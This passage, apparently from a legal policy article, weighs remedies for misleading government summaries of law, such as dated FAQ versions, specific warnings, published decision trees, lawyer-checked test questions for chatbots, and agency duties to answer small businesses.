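No controlled experiment seems to have tested whether any of the six remedies reduces readers' mistakes, and the fact that a remedy is in use shows only that it is feasible.

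**Dated versions** let people prove what guidance said when they relied on it. Current Federal Tax Developments' *IRS Issues Statement on Taxpayers' Reliance on IRS FAQs* (2021) points out that before 2021 a tax adviser might have had to check every relevant FAQ daily to notice a change made just before a client filed a return. The IRS now dates its most significant FAQs on new tax laws and keeps the old versions online. BIS could have done the same with its press release on Huawei chips, which it corrected without changing the date. The Administrative Conference of the United States recommended in 2021 that agencies keep withdrawn guidance available and label it as no longer in effect, but agencies are free to ignore this recommendation.

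**Links and warnings** deal with the summary's content. In 2022 the Administrative Conference recommended that agencies with automated tools give users access to the underlying law, tell them when it is unsettled or depends heavily on the facts, and let them keep a dated record of the answer. It also asked agencies to decide whether relying on a tool should protect people from penalties, and to announce that decision prominently. Blank and Osofsky did the research behind these recommendations, including interviews with officials, and develop it in their book *Automated Agencies* (2025). They argue that automation intensifies simplexity, and they want agencies to be more open about the tools' limits and fairer to people who rely on them.

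A link helps only readers who click on it and can understand the article. A specific warning, such as "This answer leaves out an exception for surgery after an illness", is probably better because it alerts a cancer patient to keep reading, which a general disclaimer like "this is not legal advice" does not. But a summary with a warning at every simplification would soon be as long as the law, so writers would have to choose the exceptions that affect the most people or would cause the most harm if missed.

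Researchers could test this cheaply by adding a version with warnings to a survey like Cauble's. With about 380 readers for each version, they would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall from 47 to 37 per cent in the share of wrong answers about artificial teeth.

Public comment can catch an error before anyone relies on it, but it takes time and favours groups with the resources to take part. The authority can also ignore the comments, as civil society groups found when they gave their views on the definition of AI.

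**Published decision trees** would suit compliance checkers and other tools with fixed questions. A lawyer who saw the whole tree could notice within minutes a question like the one that widened the ban on biometric identification. Without the tree, someone would have to try every combination of answers to find it. A chatbot built on a language model has no tree to publish, but its operator could publish a set of test questions with answers checked by lawyers, and run them again whenever the model or the law changes. Such tests might have helped New York City find its chatbot's errors before reporters did.

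**A duty to answer** would help people when no summary covers their situation. A 1996 US statute requires federal agencies to answer small businesses' questions where appropriate. If an agency later brings a case, the business can use the answer as evidence that a proposed fine is unreasonable. The AI Act requires member states to advise smaller companies through dedicated channels, and the Commission has run a service desk for questions about the Act since October 2025, but neither arrangement makes the answers binding.

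Individual answers can also contradict one another, as the SEC's telephone advice did, unless the authority publishes them with the names removed. The IRS publishes its private letter rulings this way, and it normally has to honour a ruling for the taxpayer who requested it if the facts they gave were complete and accurate. A ruling can cost tens of thousands of dollars. The fee is lower for people with modest incomes, but the smallest businesses, which depend most on free summaries, are still the least likely to request a ruling.
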